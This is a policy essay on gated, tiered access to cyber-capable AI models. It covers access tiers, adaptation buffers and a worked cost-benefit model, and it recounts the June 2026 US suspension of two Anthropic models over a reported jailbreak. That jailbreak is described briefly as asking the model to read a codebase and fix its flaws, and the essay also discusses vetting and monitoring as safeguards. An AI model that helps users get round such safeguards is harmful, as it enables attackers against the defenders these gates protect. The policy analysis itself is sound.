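3. The gate can admit honest users without too many mistakes.
4. The honest people it wrongly keeps out lose less than the prevented attacks would have cost.
5. Whoever runs the gate is fit to decide.

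Policy researchers call the broader idea differential access. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) say they coined the term in a May 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. The "differential" is the gap between what attackers and defenders can do, and the aim is to make it as wide as possible in defenders' favor. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* describes a two-part strategy of getting defenders to adopt AI tools and limiting access to abilities that threaten national security.

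The institute proposes three levels of restriction. Developers should promote low-risk abilities to everyone, offer riskier ones to verified users, and deny access to the most dangerous ones by default. Even at the strictest level, it wants defenders to benefit. For example, a developer could run its model against a hospital's network, imitating a foreign state's hackers, and share the findings with the hospital without letting it use the model.

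Most access tiers of late 2026 belong to the middle level. Ee and Kraprayoon wrote in June that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for turning access into better defenses at the organizations that most need them.

### Real uplift

Whether a model gives attackers real uplift depends on the task. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened company network without help, which no open-weight model is known to have done. But Anthropic found that even much weaker models could write the exploit in the Amazon report that led to the June export controls, so blocking that task did not take a capability away from attackers.

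The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, accepts that powerful AI in attackers' hands could pose profound risks, but thinks there is a better strategy than tiered access. Attackers exploit flaws in software, as they always have, so defenders need to find and patch them. Supporters of open release add that when more people can search for flaws, more get fixed.

These are good reasons to patch faster and to stop restricting what attackers can already get elsewhere, but they are less convincing as objections to gating the newest abilities. If everyone gets access on the same day to a model that finds new flaws, attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to write, test and install a patch. The premise therefore holds for a fairly short list of tasks, which a developer should revise whenever a widely available model can do one of them equally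 well.

### Enough time

Some researchers call the months before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an adaptation buffer. In June, Ee and Kraprayoon estimated that open-weight models lag by about eight months, but AISI's latest measurement is only four or five. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, it said that models with Mythos-level cyber abilities could become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro reached that level in about four months, sooner than Anthropic had forecast.

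The buffer may be even shorter against a rival state. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says most assessments expect China to have comparable models within a year, if it doesn't already. A gate could therefore delay a ransomware gang by months, but a Chinese intelligence agency by much less.

Defenders can also waste the time that restricted access gives them. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a quarantine and cite the end of China's "zero Covid" policy as a warning. China had kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were relatively weak and too few elderly people had taken them, so many people died after it reopened.

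Software shows signs of the same problem. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The partners had an excellent tool for finding flaws, but that was no longer the hard part of reducing risk.

Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to help with the rest. Officials would decide which defenders need help first, pay for turning models into tools that a hospital or water company can safely run, and send engineers to install them. One American program, UPGRADE, is already spending more than $40 million on automatic patching for hospitals, and one of its teams is building digital copies of hospital networks for testing. A few months' delay helps a hospital with automatic patching much more than one that still installs every update by hand.

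### Tolerable mistakes

Well-funded attackers are the most likely to pass vetting, and monitoring won't catch all of them. People who want stricter limits can reasonably argue that no check is good enough for a model that could help shut down a power grid. That argument is much weaker for malware analysis, where a hostile user who gains access benefits little.

It is also unclear what counts as a mistake, because developers turn away some honest applicants on purpose. In October, Anthropic listed its reasons for refusing organizations, and several were unrelated to honesty. It considers the laws where an organization operates and the risk that someone could compel the organization to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

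These concerns are reasonable, since an honest firm may still have to obey its government. But better identity checks won't reduce refusals based on a firm's country. A security company could prove its identity and honesty and still be ineligible.

### What the excluded lose

The people a gate wrongly excludes tend to have the fewest alternatives. Hugging Face could switch to an open-weight model during an attack, but most hospitals could not. Wrongful exclusion also harms others. If a volunteer maintainer can't get help with a flaw in a login program, every hospital that uses the program keeps the flaw.

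A developer can reduce these losses by sharing the model's results instead of giving access to the model. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched in October, regularly scans open-source projects for free with the company's strongest models. Its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program sends engineers to organizations that protect the control systems behind power grids, water systems and transportation networks. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest giving priority to cloud companies and managed security providers, because each one protects many customers.

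Such services protect more people for each person admitted, and a criminal can do less with a scan that someone else chose than with access to the model. But the maintainer has to accept the developer's choice of what to scan and when. Scans also give her more reports to handle, and they don't help a student who wants to learn to find flaws herself.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model with invented numbers can combine these four premises. As in the earlier admissions example, 9,900 honest people and 100 hostile ones apply, and the gate admits 90% of the honest and 5% of the hostile applicants. Suppose each honest user produces a benefit of 1 and each hostile user causes a harm of 200.

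- Open access: 9,900 × 1 − 100 × 200 = −10,100
- Gated access: 8,910 × 1 − 5 × 200 = 7,910
- Refusing everyone: 0

The gate prevents 19,000 units of harm and loses 990 units of benefit, so the net gain is large. However, this assumes that neither side has an alternative to the model.

Let *a* be the share of the harmful effect that attackers could achieve with other tools, and *d* the share of the benefit that defenders could get from other tools. Only the remainder depends on the gate, so its advantage over open access is:

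19,000 × (1 − *a*) − 990 × (1 − *d*)

If defenders have no alternatives, this falls to zero when *a* reaches about 95%. Beyond that point, the gate prevents too little harm to justify excluding 990 honest people.

| Assumption | Open access | Gate | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternatives for anyone | −10,100 | 7,910 | Gate |
| Attackers get 50% of the effect elsewhere | −100 | 8,410 | Gate |
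| Attackers get 95% elsewhere | 8,900 | 8,860 | Open access, barely |
| Attackers get 95% elsewhere, defenders 50% | 3,950 | 4,405 | Gate |
| Attackers get nothing elsewhere, defenders 90% | −19,010 | −109 | Refuse everyone |
| No alternatives, but the five admitted attackers would do half of all the harm | −10,100 | −1,090 | Refuse everyone |

Better alternatives for defenders strengthen the case for gated access over open access, because wrongly excluded people lose less. If those alternatives are good enough, they can even justify refusing everyone. When attackers and defenders can get the same share of this help elsewhere, gated access is still better than open access, but by a smaller margin. But attackers probably make better use of the alternatives, since a gang can tolerate an unreliable model or a stolen account and a hospital can't, and this favors open access.

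The last row reflects the worry about well-funded attackers. In this example, refusing everyone is better than the gate if the five attackers who get in would do more than about 45% of the harm that all 100 would do. This is a serious possibility for attacks on power grids, where one capable group could do more damage than dozens of amateurs.

The calculation so far leaves out people who never apply. If nobody had alternatives, open access would match the gate if it attracted about 18,000 additional honest users whom the gate had deterred. That would be a very large effect, with nearly two people deterred for every honest applicant. Just 90 additional hostile users would also be enough to cancel the gain.

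Most of the inputs are unknown. Even developers can't be sure how many approved users are hostile, because an undetected attacker looks like an honest customer. The harm figure of 200 is the least certain input. Attackers' alternatives are the best studied, but researchers have measured them as a lag in months, and nobody knows how to convert four months into a value of *a*.

The value of *a* also varies by task. It is probably close to 100% for finding simple flaws in source code, which supports Anthropic's decision to let everyone use its newer models for this. It is probably much lower for breaking into a hardened network.

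### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Even a gate that passes this calculation can be run by the wrong party. A gatekeeper needs to understand the model, have little to gain from the decision, and be accountable for its mistakes. In June 2026, the US government overruled Anthropic's decision about who could use its models, exposing weaknesses in both as gatekeepers.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

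Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) states that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of American export control powers of this kind.

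The order did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, who lost access only because the company couldn't check users' nationality in time.

The administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, according to Fortune (2026). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release as soon as possible (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. It said new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every company.

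After two weeks of daily talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on June 26. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place (Engadget, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, 2026). The approval covered more than 100 American companies and institutions, but it was unclear which ones (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

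Besides training the new classifier, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work toward a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

These sources establish that the Commerce Department imposed the controls over a reported jailbreak and lifted them after Anthropic changed its safeguards, but not that the jailbreak was dangerous. Most of the technical account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting the controls lifted. But officials offered no competing account in their public statements, and Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing center, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

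The stated reason is especially hard to apply to Mythos 5. Glasswing partners already had permission to use a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards matters little to them. Yet the order cut off the foreign partners, and Anthropic's response cut off the rest. Many of them were defenders whom Anthropic had chosen because they protect important software.

### Companies as kingmakers

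The government's intervention was unusual, and in most cases the developer alone decides who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes organizations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies had long competed on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also needed a developer's approval. Axios adds that selective access lets developers profit from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from criminals.

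Anthropic's early choices could look odd from outside. In April, CISA, the agency responsible for defending American civilian networks, did not have Mythos Preview, although some other government agencies were using it (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The reason is unclear, so this doesn't show that Anthropic chose badly. But no public rule let CISA, or anyone else, work out whether it qualified for access.

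Developers also have a commercial interest in who gets access. Anthropic sells a code-scanning product, so some of the security companies that apply for its strongest models may be its competitors. There is no good evidence that it has refused anyone for this reason, but a rejected competitor would have trouble finding out whether it had. Even an honest reviewer may find it easier to approve a large customer than a small rival.

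The public also has to trust a developer's judgment about its own safeguards. Anthropic announced its expansion of Glasswing on June 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). It said then that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public. There may be no contradiction, since Fable's safeguards are meant to block the most dangerous of those abilities, and government and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break them. But customers had no independent way to judge whether the safeguards were ready.

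There is a good case for leaving many decisions with the developer anyway. It knows what its model can do, sees how people use it, and can suspend an account within minutes. Anthropic's application forms and published criteria have also made the process fairer than it was during the lobbying in the spring.

Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest tier, without new approval for current models, while newcomers have to go through the full review. This avoids interrupting existing members' work, but it also lets the companies Anthropic invited keep some of their lead over equally qualified ones it didn't invite.

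Developers are weakest on accountability. In June, Anthropic said that government decisions to block a model should follow a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its own program falls short of that standard, because Anthropic keeps broad discretion over access and its published terms don't promise rejected applicants a reason or an appeal. A private company owes its customers less than a government owes its citizens, but the standard applies more strongly as defenders come to depend on the company's models.

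### Defenders outside the United States

Foreign defenders depend on decisions by both an American company and the American government. Glasswing's first members were mostly large US firms. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), published by the British think tank Chatham House, reports that by June Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos, Anthropic had offered access to the EU, and OpenAI had decided to give the European Commission access to its cyber model. SiliconANGLE, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received Mythos. Chatham House found that most other governments had nothing comparable.

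The June order showed how easily foreign defenders could lose this access. It applied to every foreign national, even those from allied countries. The partial approval two weeks later helped only American organizations. When the controls ended on June 30, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its international partners could regain access to Mythos 5. American export rules for hacking tools are more precise, because License Exception ACE treats a private hospital in a friendly country differently from a hostile state's ministry.

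Foreign organizations no longer need an invitation to apply, but the US government still takes part in every review for Specialized Access. A German company that wants to test the controls of its own power grid may therefore need the US government's cooperation, even if German regulators have consented in writing. Anthropic's application guidance doesn't specify which details American officials see or whether they can veto an application.

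The government has a legitimate reason to be involved, because its intelligence agencies may know that a company is a front, which Anthropic could never learn from a business registry. But some of those agencies also break into foreign networks, and they would be interested in a list of foreign power companies and the weaknesses those companies want to test. An allied government could reasonably ask to do the review itself and send Anthropic only the result.

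### Other possible gatekeepers

Alternatively, the government could run the gate under published rules. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, say company programs are too narrow and propose a federal differential access program. A government could include water utilities and public hospitals that have no commercial value to a developer. It could also pay for the engineers they need.

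But governments have mixed motives too. In spring 2026, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos, partly because it thought the company didn't have enough computing power, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). That concern is more about who gets scarce capacity than whether the new users are safe.

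Developers want clearer rules but disagree somewhat about how much power the government should have. An executive order of June 2 set up a framework for voluntary vetting of the most powerful models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from late June, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted the administration to turn this framework into a formal process that would replace case-by-case decisions. Anthropic has said the government should have the legal power to block unsafe releases. OpenAI, which had just received permission for a limited preview of GPT-5.6, said that government approval of access should not become "the long-term default".

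Professional bodies such as CREST and FIRST are another possibility, and Anthropic already accepts their approval as evidence. They understand security work better than most officials, and they could discipline members who misuse a model. But their members have a commercial interest in keeping newcomers out, and self-taught researchers often don't belong to any such body. The bodies also can't see what a member does with a model after approval, so the developer would still have to monitor its use.

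A more promising idea is an independent credential that several developers accept. A researcher would prove her identity and record once, to an issuer that sells neither AI models nor security services, instead of sending her passport to every company. The issuer would give her a digital credential that expires after perhaps a year, and each developer would check it before deciding which tier to offer her.

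Anthropic's approval currently covers one account and doesn't carry over to an applicant's other organizations or to OpenAI.

With a shared credential, each of the issuer's decisions, good or bad, would affect access at every participating developer. If the issuer discovered that someone was selling exploits to criminals, it could end that person's access everywhere on the same day. If it wrongly rejected an honest researcher, every participating developer might turn her away, whereas now she can try another company. Attackers would also have one very valuable database to steal. For these reasons, developers should accept the credential as sufficient evidence of identity but accept other evidence too, and more than one organization should be able to issue it.

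Giving rejected applicants reasons and a chance to appeal could improve any of these systems, and developers could start right away. Anthropic already publishes its general grounds for refusal. Telling an applicant whether she was refused because of her documents, her line of work or her country would reveal little more to an attacker, and honest applicants wouldn't have to guess.

Under the invented numbers from the earlier calculation, an appeal that repeated the same check for everyone rejected would, as in the admissions example, let in another 891 honest people and about five attackers. The added harm of about 950 would slightly outweigh the added benefit of 891. An appeal that admitted half of the wrongly rejected people and only one more attacker would add 495 in benefit and 200 in harm. It is therefore worth having a different reviewer consider new evidence, such as a call to a client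 or a vendor who has received the applicant's reports.

Gatekeeping would probably work best if developers set the tiers and monitored their use, independent issuers checked identity and experience, and a body outside the company heard appeals. Governments would set minimum legal standards and give written reasons when they block a model. None of the programs in force in late 2026 works this way, so the premise that the gatekeeper is fit for the role is currently the weakest of the five.
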